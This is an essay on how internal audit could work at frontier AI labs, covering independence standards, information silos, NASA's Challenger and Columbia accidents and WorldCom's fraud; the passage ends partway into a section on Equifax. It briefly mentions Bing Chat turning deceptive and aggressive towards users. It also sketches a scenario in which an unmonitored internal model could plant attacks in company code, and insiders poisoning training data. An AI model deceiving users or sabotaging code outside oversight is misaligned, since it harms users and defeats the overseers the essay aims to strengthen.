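# Internal audit at frontier AI labs: who holds the information, and who the auditors answer to

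## What internal audit is and what it needs to know inside an AI lab

Internal audit is a standing team inside a company that tests how the company governs itself, manages its risks and runs its controls. It reports to the board of directors rather than to the executives, and its head is usually called the chief audit executive. A control is any step meant to limit a risk, such as requiring a second signature on a payment or locking a server room. The team provides assurance, which is a statement, backed by evidence, that a control or process works as claimed. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces the discipline to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, writes the profession's rules, currently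 the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024).

Boards want this because they see little for themselves. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Those executives may tell directors what they want to hear. A chief risk officer, who is an executive, tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that account. Schuett saw no sign of an internal audit function at the frontier AI labs (the companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems). He was working from public documents, though, and labs may have had arrangements they did not publish.

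How much an internal audit team could do at a frontier AI lab depends on whether it can find a serious danger when the facts about it are scattered across several teams, and whether it can tell the board about that danger when the executives would rather it did not.

### What internal audit is not

AI researchers often use "internal audit" for any check a company runs on itself, such as an engineer examining her own company's model. Here the term has its corporate governance meaning, which is a function with a fixed remit and a reporting line to the board.

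External audit is done by an outside firm, such as the accountants who check a company's financial statements against an accounting standard. External auditors have more distance from the company but usually know the business less well. The IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, an explanatory paper from December 2020, cites a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which internal auditors had detected 15% of reported fraud cases and external auditors 4%. Tips were the most common source, at 40%. The comparison probably overstates internal auditors' advantage, because the IIA has an interest in promoting the profession and accountants who audit financial statements are not mainly trying to catch fraud. Internal auditors don't have to be employees. A company can hire an outside firm to run its internal audit, and the same Standards then apply to that firm.

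Model evaluation measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. METR, a research organisation, for example, gives models long tasks to do on their own and records how well they do. In red-teaming, people attack a model or a computer system to find out how it fails. Both produce facts about a model or system, whereas an internal auditor mostly examines the process around those facts, including whether the team ran the tests that company policy requires, whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability, and whether the people who approved the release had read the results. The auditor may well commission a red team as part of an audit.

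Compliance staff work for management and help the company obey laws and its own policies from day to day. Internal auditors check, among other things, whether the compliance staff do this well.

### The three lines model, and where a safety team sits

The IIA's usual picture of this division of labour is the three lines model. People in first-line roles make and deliver the product and own the risks that come with it. Second-line specialists advise, monitor and challenge them. Internal audit is the third line, and it checks both. The IIA stresses that these are roles and that one team can hold more than one of them. On its definitions the typical teams of an AI lab fall out roughly like this:

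| Team | Role | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Training and product | First line | Building the model, giving people access to it, and owning the risks that follow |
| Security | First line when it runs servers and access systems; second line when it sets rules and monitors others | Keeping models and systems out of the wrong hands |
| Safety evaluation | Second line; first line where a model's own developers run the tests | Measuring dangerous abilities and testing safeguards |
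| Risk oversight, such as a chief risk officer | Second line | Telling executives and the board how large the risks are |
| Internal audit | Third line | Telling the board how far it can trust all of the above |

People mistake safety evaluation for internal audit because a safety team also tests other people's work and often brings bad news. The IIA accepts that risk specialists who only monitor, assess and report are doing something close to an auditor's job. But it describes those who set limits, write policy or design safeguards as "in the kitchen making sausages", meaning that they take part in the work an auditor would review.

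Suppose a safety team tests a model, finds it borderline, agrees with the product team on an extra filter and votes for release. Six months later, the board asks whether the release process works. The safety team would have to review its own decision, and that conflict would remain however skilled or honest the team was. Reporting directly to the board would not make the team independent, since the IIA counts even a chief risk officer who reports to the board as part of management. A board may combine the roles, but it then has to get an independent view from someone else.

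The IIA applies the same reasoning to individuals. It presumes that auditors have lost their objectivity if they give assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. This is awkward for AI labs because few people can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was a good one, and a lab that wants such people as auditors will look first at its own safety staff. Gomez and colleagues see the same problem and want a clear cooling-off period for safety staff who become auditors.

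### The conditions of independence

The IIA defines independence as freedom from conditions that would keep the audit team from working without bias. Its Standards set out fairly concrete arrangements for achieving this.

An internal audit team must have a charter, a written document in which the board sets out what the team may examine, what services it provides and to whom it reports. A manager who refuses to let an auditor examine something within that scope is then opposing a decision of the board.

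The chief audit executive reports directly to the board, and the two meet periodically without executives in the room. The IIA recommends at least one such meeting a year and regards quarterly meetings as better practice. Once a year the chief audit executive must also confirm to the board that the team is still independent, and report any incident that may have compromised its independence. For administrative matters, such as expenses and personnel, the IIA prefers that the chief audit executive report to the chief executive. The IIA warns that independence may be impaired when internal audit reviews an area run by the senior executive to whom the chief audit executive reports administratively, but it expressly exempts the chief executive. This exception may do little harm in a company where the chief executive is not closely involved in the process under audit. At a lab whose chief executive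 personally decides on releases, it would cover those decisions, which are the most important ones to audit.

Under the Standards, the board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, but only gives senior management "input" on the executive's pay. In 2020, by contrast, the IIA wrote that the audit committee (the group of directors who oversee audit) oversees compensation as well as hiring and firing. A board that wants control over all three would have to go beyond the current Standards. The IIA does warn against some pay schemes, such as those that depend mainly on the opinions of the managers under audit or on the number of problems found, and it notes that investments can create a conflict of interest. An auditor at an AI lab whose shares in the lab gain value with each release would seem to have such a conflict.

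Auditors also need unrestricted access to the data, records, people and premises their work requires. The IIA's examples of interference include managers who hand over information late, restrict access to staff or systems, or press auditors to change a finding. But AI labs have a serious reason to limit staff to the information their task requires (need-to-know access), because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has in effect stolen the model. Gomez and colleagues discuss compromises such as sealed rooms where auditors can examine material without taking it away. Where even that is impossible, they want auditors to offer only "limited assurance" and to explain what they could not examine.

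The last condition is disclosure. If managers or a lack of resources keep auditors from doing the work they planned, the auditors first raise the problem with management. If that fails, the chief audit executive must report it to the board. A board that learns the auditors could not get the access logs has useful information, even though it still does not know what is in the logs.

None of this binds a board as a law would, and any legal duties come from other sources. According to *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024*, a guidance note from the accountancy firm BDO, the Standards' drafters first specified responsibilities for the board, but removed them after consultation because an audit team cannot control what its board does. The duties remain in the Standards as "essential conditions". If a board refuses one, the chief audit executive must explain the consequences and may have to record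 that the team cannot conform to the Standards.

### What there is to know inside a lab

An auditor at a lab needs facts of three kinds, and different teams usually produce them.

Capability information describes what a model can do. It includes test scores, results of evaluations for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a network), and measurements of uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Evaluation teams produce much of this information. The people training a model also test checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training, so they may learn about a new ability before anyone else.

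Security information covers how the lab protects its models and systems, including who can access an unreleased model, where the weights are, who changed which code, and what intruders have tried. The security and infrastructure teams hold most of it.

Safety information concerns how models behave and how well the safeguards work. It includes red-team reports, the rates at which filters miss harmful output, and records of incidents after release. Safety researchers, safeguard engineers and incident responders each hold some of it.

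Auditors also care what form the evidence takes. Gomez and colleagues, borrowing a scheme from earlier work on outside compliance reviews, distinguish structural information (organisation charts, policies, board minutes), procedural information (instructions and system documentation), operational information (interviews, walkthroughs, incident records) and technical information (logs, test results, the weights themselves). Charts, policies and instructions are enough to judge whether a control is well designed, but to judge whether it works, an auditor also needs to talk to the people who operate it and look at what the systems recorded. Labs guard this operational and technical information most closely.

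### One audit from start to finish

An internal auditor might ask whether the lab tested every model before its own staff used it. Labs often use a model inside the company ("internal deployment") before the public sees it. The lab and audit figures in the example below are invented, but the audit stages follow Gomez and colleagues and the IIA.

The question first has to get onto the audit plan. Auditors keep a register of rated risks, list the parts of the company they could examine, and propose a plan for the board to approve. In Gomez and colleagues' sample register, theft of the weights by a foreign state rates 15, an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability rates 10, and internal misuse of an unreleased model rates 8. The last two have no date of last assessment. Their sample plan allots 100 days to evaluations of hacking ability, 100 to the filters on harmful output and 80 to incident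 response, but leaves out internal use. These are only illustrations, but they suggest how a plan that follows the ratings can omit a risk that nobody has yet examined, so the chief audit executive may have to argue for including it.

Next the auditors need criteria to judge the lab against. The natural choice is the lab's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. Suppose the framework requires tests before "deployment", meaning public release. Staff could then use an untested model without breaching it. The IIA requires auditors who find the criteria inadequate to identify better ones in discussion with the board or senior management. Here they settle on a simple criterion, that nobody except the testers uses a model until the testers have finished. They also set the scope, for example all models over a six-month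 period, including modified versions. If the research director insists on leaving out experimental versions, the disagreement goes to the board.

In the fieldwork, the auditors have to start from the security team's access logs, which show the models that staff actually used, and look for a matching test in the evaluation team's records. If they started from the evaluation team's list of tested models, they would miss any model that was used without being tested. Names will not always match, so they ask the training team which model is which. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cryptographic check, in effect a comparison of digital fingerprints, to confirm that the lab released the same version the evaluators tested. The same check works for models used internally. Finally, the auditors compare dates and ask some engineers how they got access.

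Suppose the logs contain 40 models. Thirty-six were tested before their first use, three were tested afterwards, and one, a modified version of an older model, was never tested. A finding, in the IIA's sense, is a gap between the criteria and the actual state of affairs, so the four models that were not tested before use are a finding. The auditors look for the root cause and discover that the access system opens each model to staff as soon as training ends, without checking the evaluation records. If the lab had deleted its logs after a month, the auditors could not have answered a question about "every" model and would have had to tell the board so.

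The report goes to management and the board. In the format that Gomez and colleagues illustrate, it rates the finding, explains the possible harm, recommends a remedy and records management's response, including who is responsible for the work and when it is due. Here the remedy is to keep each model locked until the evaluators approve it. The training team may object that the modification was too minor to need a test. The auditors should listen and correct any factual errors they have made, but the IIA forbids them to conceal or omit a finding. If the chief audit executive and the executives still disagree, the board must get the facts and decide whether to step in.

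After the due date, the auditors come back and ask for evidence of the repair beyond a note from the team saying the work is complete. They might draw a fresh sample of models from the logs, or ask an ordinary engineer to try to open a model that nobody has tested. If the engineer succeeds, the finding stays open and the board hears about it again.

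## How dividing information between teams can hide a risk from an auditor

An auditor who checks whether a lab tested its models before staff used them has to compare records from two or three teams. Some risks involve more teams than that, and it may not have occurred to anyone that the facts those teams hold are related.

In *Information About Data*, Diamantis, Sun and Nithyanand (2026) define what it takes for a company to know something. Their subject is how companies handle customers' personal data, but the definition applies equally well to AI labs. Under the most common legal test in the United States, a company knows whatever any one of its employees knows. Diamantis et al. reject this test because a company can go ahead with a project that one employee knows will fail. They argue that a company knows a fact only if someone has put it into a form other people can understand and the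 units that must act on it have received it. General Motors seems to have fallen short of this standard. Its officials said it collected only anonymised location data, while the company was advertising the same programme to drivers as a way to lower their own insurance premiums.

Diamantis and his co-authors also surveyed 197 employees of American firms that handle sensitive data. Respondents averaged 4.2 out of 5 for awareness of their own firm's practices and 3.9 for communication between units. The awareness score may be too high, because people can't mark themselves down for not knowing about a practice they have never heard of.

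### Facts that look harmless apart

Suppose the evaluation team at a lab knows that a new model can write working attacks on software. The safeguards team knows that the copy used inside the company never refuses a request, because researchers need a version that always complies. The infrastructure team knows that this copy can change the company's own code, and the security team knows that nobody reads the log of those changes. Each team might regard its fact as ordinary. Together, the four facts mean that the model could plant an attack in the company's code while nobody was checking its changes.

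The probabilities here and below are invented for illustration. If each team tells the auditor its fact with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the auditor gets all four with probability 0.8^4, or about 41%. The chance of getting exactly three is 4 × 0.8^3 × 0.2, also about 41%. So the auditor is as likely to be missing exactly one fact as to have them all, and three facts may not look alarming. An auditor who hasn't heard that nobody reads the log would see a powerful tool and presume that someone is supervising it.

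The auditor has to ask every team for plain facts, such as which models can change code and who reviews the changes, and then consider the answers together. Asking each team to report its "serious risks" won't help much, because no team in this example has one to report.

Need-to-know rules make it harder for an auditor to spot a risk when the relevant facts are divided between teams. The rules usually require people to explain why they need a fact before they see it, but an auditor may only discover why a fact matters after seeing it next to another one. The rules also keep the teams from connecting the facts themselves. If the managers under audit decide who needs to know, they have some control over what the auditor can find, regardless of the access granted in the audit charter.

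### Summaries, and structural secrecy at NASA

Directors can't read every test log, so managers summarise them. If a report passes through three levels of management and each level has a 70% chance of keeping a warning in it, the warning has about a 34% chance (0.7^3) of reaching the directors.

The board is much more likely to hear about the risk if someone connects the facts at the working level. If an engineer collects all four facts there and sends up a single warning, the board hears it with probability 0.41 × 0.34, or about 14%. If each fact has to go up through the three levels separately, and only someone at the top could connect them, the probability falls to (0.8 × 0.343)^4, or about 0.6%.

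The best-known study of how this happens is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had got past the O-rings, the rubber seals between segments of the booster rockets. Vaughan argues that the launch was a disastrous mistake but that the managers involved were not guilty of misconduct. She later worked for the board that investigated the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. In *Changing NASA* (2006), she compares the two accidents and uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way NASA's organisation concealed the seriousness of a problem from the people who oversaw it and could have stepped in, which can happen even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

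The design specifications did not allow gas to erode the O-ring seals, but it eroded one on the second shuttle flight. The engineers themselves analysed the damage, calculated a safety margin and concluded that the seal could tolerate more. That decision became the precedent for the next one. Some later flights came back with little or no damage, so the engineers believed they had understood and fixed the problem, and NASA downgraded it in its official risk categories.

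Before each launch, NASA held a four-tier Flight Readiness Review that was open to everyone and meant to be adversarial. But the reviewers depended on the project groups for engineering information and analysis. The groups told them the erosion was acceptable, and they endorsed that conclusion. In the simple model of summaries above, a warning can get lost at any level, but at NASA the working engineers had already reinterpreted the warning, and the managers above them passed on the reinterpretation quite faithfully.

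Extra layers of review add little when the reviewers all rely on the same analysis. If four reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting an error, at least one of them would spot it 94% of the time. If the shared analysis misleads all four in the same way, the chance stays at 50%.

NASA's internal safety staff couldn't correct this. They depended on the agency for money and authority, and they couldn't run their own tests to challenge the engineers' assessment. They generally heard about a problem only if the engineers had already called it serious. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected too rarely to make up for this. On the evening before the launch, 34 people in three locations held a teleconference about the cold weather, and nobody told a safety representative about it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against launching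 below 53°F. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, according to *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the 'Normalization of Deviance'* in Columbia Magazine, and Challenger launched at 36°F.

The Columbia accident suggests that giving an auditor all the facts may not be enough. A piece of foam hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and videos of the strike circulated throughout NASA during the 16-day flight. Safety staff attended the management team's meetings but, by Vaughan's account, raised no objections. They depended on others for information and had little authority, and NASA had classed foam damage as a maintenance issue since the first shuttle flight in 1981. An auditor also needs the expertise to interpret the facts differently from the people who produced them, and the standing to say so.

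### Evidence that nobody produces or writes down

Records are often missing for mundane reasons. Diamantis and colleagues point out that a firm may never have made anyone responsible for writing the report, or that its engineers may write it in language that lawyers and executives can't follow. But a company can also benefit from not knowing, because ignorance is a common defence in court and in public.

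*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) focuses on such incentives. It identifies four types of practice, drawn from the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, that can keep evidence of risk from the people who need it.

*Information generation* concerns which research a company does and how. If a lab never tests whether its internal model could tamper with code, it has no bad result to hide, and an auditor who reviews only the existing test reports would find nothing wrong. To notice the missing test, the auditor would have to start from a list of the tests the lab ought to have run.

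*Information visibility* is about who sees the results, both inside and outside the company. For example, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the relevant information about tobacco came to light only through litigation, by which time the consequences for public health were devastating. The report describes a similar imbalance in AI, where the labs know the most about their own models' capabilities and risks.

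With *perceived information credibility*, people may see the evidence but learn to discount it. The shuttle engineers faced a similar problem, although Vaughan doesn't think anyone set out to mislead. Managers wanted numbers that the engineers could not fully supply for such cold weather, and asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. An auditor at a lab might therefore ask which side had to prove its case after a worrying test result.

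*Information acknowledgment* concerns whether a company admits that a risk exists. Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing announced in February 2023, sometimes became deceptive and aggressive towards users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises Microsoft for never publishing a report on the incident. Microsoft may have written one for its own use, and an internal auditor, unlike the public, could have asked for it.

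Ezell and Bucknall discuss remedies that include outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection, compulsory experiments, limits on confidentiality and wider legal privileges. The last two seem to work against each other. Limits on confidentiality would make it harder for a company to keep a damaging record secret. Wider privileges might make staff more willing to write that record, if they knew an opponent could not use it against the company in court. It is hard to say which effect would be larger at an AI lab. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic and argues that better documentation of risk management can make frontier AI development both safer and cheaper.

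A record may also exist but belong to another company. NASA moved more of its safety oversight to contractors to save money, and the presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that the agency had become dependent on them. An AI lab could become similarly dependent if an outside firm runs its evaluations and keeps the logs. The audit charter entitles auditors to access their own company's staff and records, but it doesn't bind the outside firm. Unless the lab's contract includes a right to the raw records and a minimum time for keeping them, the auditor may have only the contractor's summary.

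### Staff who keep silent

At NASA, engineers took their concerns up to a certain level, then stopped because the managers' response discouraged and intimidated them. Other people had useful information but worked in the wrong place, had the wrong specialism or ranked too low to feel they could speak.

Employees at AI companies have additional reasons to be careful about speaking up. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (2025) cites anonymous surveys in which staff said they feared retaliation. It says they had no dedicated whistleblower protections at the time and had to rely on patchy state laws or securities rules. Tech Policy Press, in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, also cites restrictive non-disclosure agreements and the risk that a company will claw back a departing employee's shares.

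These sources are mostly about disclosure to governments or the public. Talking to an internal auditor should be easier, since the auditor works for the same company and a non-disclosure agreement would not normally prevent it. But a manager may still guess who talked, especially if only five people knew the fact. An auditor can partly address this by asking everyone on a team direct questions. An engineer who would never volunteer a concern may well answer truthfully when asked, and the answer is harder to trace to one person.

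### What a shared record changes

Suppose each of the four teams must also enter its fact in a register that auditors can read directly. If each team does so with probability 0.8, regardless of whether it also told the auditor, the auditor misses a fact only when both routes fail, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The auditor now gets all four facts with probability 0.96^4, about 85%, compared with 41% before. The auditor can also read the original entries instead of relying on the three levels of summary.

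The improvement depends on the two routes failing independently. If the same engineer decides what to mention and what to record, and omits the same things from both, the register adds nothing and the figure stays at 41%. This is a good reason to fill as much of the register as possible automatically. An access system can log every permission it grants, whether or not anyone thinks it is important.

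Dependence between the teams can raise or lower the chance that the auditor gets all four facts directly from them. If each team has an 80% chance of passing on its fact, the chance of getting all four can be anywhere from 20%, if no two teams ever fail at the same time, to 80%, if the teams always succeed or fail together. It falls to 20% in the first case because the four separate 20% failure rates add up to an 80% chance that one fact is missing.

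A release deadline is probably a more realistic source of dependence. Suppose each team passes on its fact with probability 0.95 in quiet weeks and 0.65 in weeks when everyone is rushing towards a release, and the two kinds of week are equally common. The average is still 0.8, and the overall chance of getting all four facts rises to about 50%. But it is only 18% in the release weeks, when the board most needs to know.

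A register can also hide a risk by having too many entries. The presidential commission found that NASA's critical items list contained so many problems that each one seemed less serious. An auditor may have access to four related facts scattered among 4,000 entries, but somebody still has to connect them. It helps if every entry names the model it concerns, so that the auditor can pull up everything about one model at once.

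### The case for keeping access narrow

Opening the register to all staff could help a lab detect risks, but labs have good reasons to restrict information.

If each person with access to a piece of information independently has a 1% chance of leaking it over some period, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five people (1 − 0.99^5) and about 39% with 50 (1 − 0.99^50). At an AI lab, a leak may be impossible to undo. A competitor or foreign state that has copied a model's weights can keep running the model whatever the lab does afterwards, and a detailed report on how a model helps with a biological weapon could help someone build one.

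*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes further dangers from insiders and intruders. A rogue employee with access to an internal model could misuse it directly, or alter the next model's training data to plant a hidden weakness that might persist in later models. Outsiders could break in to steal the weights or run their own jobs on the lab's computers. By April 2025, according to the paper, 20 companies had signed commitments that included protecting unreleased weights from insiders. An auditor who treats every access restriction as a cover-up would be asking these companies to weaken a control they had promised to maintain.

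Still, the same arithmetic suggests that a few auditors add fairly little to the risk of a leak. Adding two auditors raises the chance of a leak from 4.9% to 6.8% in a group of five, and from 39.5% to 40.7% in a group of 50. Opening the register to 45 more engineers would raise the chance far more, and they might not have the time or inclination to look for connections.

These figures make the auditors look somewhat safer than they are, because they count every leak as equally bad. An auditor with a full view can leak every team's secrets, while an engineer on one team can leak only that team's, so a thief would have good reason to target the auditor's account first. The independence assumption is also doubtful here, because one break-in to a shared register could expose everything in it, however few people had permission to read it.

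### What can stay unknown about models used internally

The conflict between secrecy and detection is sharpest for models that only the lab's own staff use, because the public and outside researchers can test a model once it is released. Stix and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. They say much of their account is speculative because labs had published so little about internal use.

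The most basic thing a lab may not know is what its model can do. It may test a model less thoroughly for internal use than for release, and then discover its abilities, including harmful ones, while staff are already relying on it. Until the lab discovers these abilities, an auditor can't find them in any team's files.

The safeguards may also differ. Labs experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An auditor would therefore learn little about the version staff are using from a test report on the public version. Stix and colleagues add that safeguards often reduce a model's capabilities, so labs could face pressure to weaken them for internal work. They also say that labs have less incentive to invest in safety for internal use than before a public release.

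The risk also depends on what the model can access. Stix and colleagues divide its permissions into reading, writing and executing. A model might read the company's code and research, write new code, and add that code to the company's systems without a person approving it. It might also have access to large amounts of computing power, or to the mechanisms that staff use to oversee it. A model with all these permissions is a much greater risk than the same model in a sealed test environment, and a capability score alone won't show the difference.

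Outsiders may not know the system prompt either, the standing instructions that precede whatever a user types. An employee who could set it freely might instruct a model to act in his own interest. In a somewhat related case mentioned by Stix and colleagues, the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed the reports. Staff may also retrain a base model for their own purposes. These variants can be hard to track, and colleagues may reuse them without checking them.

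Finally, it may be unclear who uses the model and for what. Access might extend to the whole company, to selected teams or to a few leaders, and other AI systems increasingly use the model too. Stix and colleagues accept that limiting access to selected teams can reduce the risk from unchecked use, but warn that it may also limit oversight of what the model can do and what people use it for. In the narrowest arrangement they describe, only the chief executive has access, which excludes even the board. Outsiders couldn't tell whether this restriction was for security or because the chief executive wanted privacy. An audit team that doesn't know a model exists also can't put it on the audit plan or complain about being denied access.

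### A wide view for a few people

At a minimum, auditors need a complete catalogue of every model and variant, every test and every log, with an owner and a date for each but without the contents. A list of unreleased models is sensitive, though much less so than their weights. With the catalogue, auditors could at least see which models have no test listed and decide what to ask for, without depending on a team to offer it.

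Some questions need only a short answer. A lab could let auditors search its systems for models that can change code, have no refusal training and have no named reviewer for their logs. From the few model names returned, the auditors would find most of the danger in the four-team example without reading any working attacks. They could then ask the evaluation team about those models.

For the rest, the lab could clear two or three auditors to see everything, perhaps with tiered access or a sealed clean room for the most sensitive material. The security team could log what these auditors open, and a director could review the log. The security team shouldn't be able to withdraw the auditors' access without telling the board, since they audit its work too.

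Signed statements could help bring the facts together before an auditor arrives. Diamantis and colleagues want companies to file detailed disclosures about their data practices with the authorities, signed by each relevant unit. They expect much of the benefit to come from preparing the form, because the units have to find out what the company does and explain it to one another. A lab could adapt this for internal models by having the heads of evaluation, safeguards, infrastructure and security all sign one description of each model before staff begin to use it. Stix and colleagues similarly propose giving cleared staff and relevant government agencies a document on capabilities, evaluations and safety measures before internal deployment. A signature proves little if people sign without reading, so auditors would need to question some signatories about the parts that other teams wrote.

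Auditors also need a way to produce their own evidence, which NASA's safety staff lacked. In the four-team example, the auditors could have a cleared engineer use the internal model to make a conspicuous but harmless change to a copy of the company's code, then see whether anyone noticed.

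## Internal auditors at WorldCom, Equifax and Wells Fargo

Internal auditors can let a serious problem through by never seeing the decisive fact, by seeing it and not reporting it, or by reporting it to people who do nothing. It matters which of these happened, because better access to records won't help an auditor whose reports are ignored. Official investigations of WorldCom, Equifax and Wells Fargo include examples of each, although one company can fail in more than one way. WorldCom's internal auditors overlooked a huge fraud in 2001 and exposed it six months later.

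### How WorldCom's auditors missed the fraud in 2001

WorldCom paid other telephone companies to use their lines. These "line costs" made up about half of its expenses, and it should have deducted them from profit as it incurred them. Instead, in 2001 and early 2002, its finance staff recorded $3.852 billion of them as assets, as if the company had bought equipment, which made it look much more profitable. Three directors who joined WorldCom's board after the fraud came out investigated it. Their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) found more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries of all kinds between 1999 and 2002. They concluded that the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, had directed the fraud with help from the controller, David Myers.

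Cynthia Cooper led an internal audit department that had 27 people by 2002. According to the organisation charts, from March 1999 she reported to both an executive and the board's audit committee, and most of the committee's members thought the department answered to them. Thornburgh (2003) found in *Second Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner* that in practice it answered to management. Sullivan, to whom Cooper reported directly from February 2000, set the department's budget, staffing, pay and bonuses with the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers. At times Sullivan also seems to have decided whether Cooper could address the audit committee. The committee's minutes mention no private session with her between 1999 and March 2002, though the minutes were unreliable and some sessions may have taken place.

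The formal reporting line could mislead even an investigator. In *First Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner*, Thornburgh (2002) said that WorldCom's internal audit department reported its findings directly to the audit committee. Seven months later, after more interviews and documents, he concluded that the department had never been truly independent.

Management's control affected what the auditors looked at. Cooper's team had to persuade Ebbers that the company needed internal auditors, and it did so largely by finding ways to save money or collect more revenue. This even shaped its risk assessments, which, according to Thornburgh, rated an area as low-risk if auditing it was unlikely to add value to the company. The team scheduled an audit of line costs almost every year, but that was always the first audit it postponed. In late 2000, Ebbers also had the team compile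 a monthly report on customer orders, which was unrelated to auditing and took up most of the staff's time for at least six months. The audit committee does not seem to have been consulted.

WorldCom's internal audit department was also small for the company's size. A benchmarking study found that it had one auditor for every 3,111 employees, compared with one for every 1,639 at other telecommunications companies.

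Cooper's charter entitled her staff to "full, free and unrestricted access" to the company's records, but few of them could open the general ledger, the central record of the company's accounts. When Myers learned in July 2001 that the auditors had begun a review of line costs, he told the employee who ran security for the accounting system to keep them out of the area that showed adjustments made at headquarters, and the employee did so.

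The auditors nevertheless came very close to finding the fraud that December, during an audit of capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lived assets. The finance staff sent them a chart that attributed $2.3 billion of spending in nine months to "Corporate". This was about a third of the company's total, and nearly as much as the $2.9 billion spent by the group that ran the telephone network. Glyn Smith, an audit manager, asked what kinds of projects made up most of it. Beresford and colleagues could not establish what answer he got, if any. Soon afterwards, somebody removed most of the $2.3 billion from the chart. The final audit report gave a figure of $174 million, with a footnote saying that it excluded "line costs", among other things.

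The auditors had the number but didn't recognise what it meant. They had limited the audit to operations, partly to avoid repeating the work of the outside accountants, Arthur Andersen. One employee said another reason was that the team didn't want to be seen digging in Sullivan's "backyard" while it reported to him. Andersen didn't cover what the internal auditors left out. WorldCom's managers had repeatedly refused to let Andersen's accountants into the general ledger, and Andersen never told the audit committee about the refusals.

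### Four weeks in 2002

In late May 2002, Cooper's team brought forward a follow-up to the capital expenditure audit and decided to check the accounting this time. People at the company gave conflicting reasons for the change. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, had begun asking questions in March, Ebbers had resigned in April, and Sullivan had recently screamed at Cooper over another audit.

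On 29 May, a finance manager told the auditors that part of a discrepancy in the spending figures came from "prepaid capacity", a term they had apparently never heard. He said he didn't understand it and sent them to Myers. Another manager did the same. According to Beresford and colleagues, both managers knew more than they admitted.

Myers tried to discourage the audit. On 4 June, he emailed Cooper to ask what there was to examine when the company was spending so little, and he raised more objections the next day. About a week later, Sullivan told her that prepaid capacity was line costs recorded as assets. He asked her to wait until the third quarter and then to examine only the second quarter's figures, because management had some things to "clean up" first, but she continued the audit.

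Gene Morse, one of her managers, got into the computerised journal system and quickly found the entries, which were very large and in round numbers. That October, The Wall Street Journal reported that a manager in the IT department had set up his access. If so, the auditors got the decisive evidence through a helpful colleague rather than through the right of access in their charter. The entries weren't well hidden. Robert Pierson, who worked in operations, had received full access to the accounting system that spring for an unrelated project and found the same sort of entries within minutes. But he didn't know what prepaid capacity was, so he couldn't tell that the accounting was improper.

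On 12 June, Cooper's team went to Max Bobbitt, the chairman of the audit committee. By then the team had found entries totalling $743 million, $941 million and $818 million in three successive quarters, about $2.5 billion in all. Bobbitt had the team discuss the entries that day with KPMG, the accountancy firm that had replaced Andersen a month earlier. He and Farrell Malone, the KPMG partner in charge, encouraged Cooper to continue, but wanted more information before taking the matter to the full committee.

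On 17 June, Cooper and Smith went from office to office asking for the documents behind the entries. Betty Vinson, an accountant, said she had made an entry without knowing what it was for. Her superior, Buford Yates, said he had no idea what prepaid capacity was. Myers, the last person they asked, admitted he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any.

On the morning of 20 June, Sullivan tried once more to delay, asking Bobbitt for the rest of the week before the committee heard anything. Bobbitt refused. The committee met that day and gave Sullivan until Monday to justify himself in writing. Some directors who weren't accountants found his explanation reasonable, and some wondered whether KPMG understood the industry. But on 24 June, both KPMG and Andersen told the committee that the accounting broke the rules. The next day, WorldCom announced that its figures had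 been false, fired Sullivan and accepted Myers's resignation.

Cooper was determined and overcame a bad reporting line, but circumstances also helped her. The chief executive had already left, the new outside accountants had no past approvals to defend, and the committee chairman had supported her since her disputes with Sullivan began that year. It is hard to know how the same audit would have gone in 2000. Employees didn't see her department as a safe place to take their suspicions. Before April 2002, apparently nobody had brought it concerns about the accounting, and one senior manager said he had never heard of it.

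WorldCom also ignored much of what its auditors did report. In November 2000, they found serious weaknesses in the system for credit and unpaid customer bills. These weaknesses had gone uncorrected since 1997, and the auditors found much the same in 2001. Thornburgh saw no sign that senior management or the audit committee had expressed concern. The committee usually received summaries, which didn't separate major findings from minor ones or consistently include management's replies. It also kept no timetable for fixing the problems auditors found.

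### Equifax: a correct finding that nobody closed

Auditors at Equifax, an American credit bureau, found the security problem two years before it let intruders steal personal data on about 148 million Americans in 2017. According to EPIC's *Senate Report Finds Equifax failed to Address Known Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), a Senate subcommittee found the company had known of weaknesses in its security for years, and a House committee had earlier called the breach "entirely preventable".

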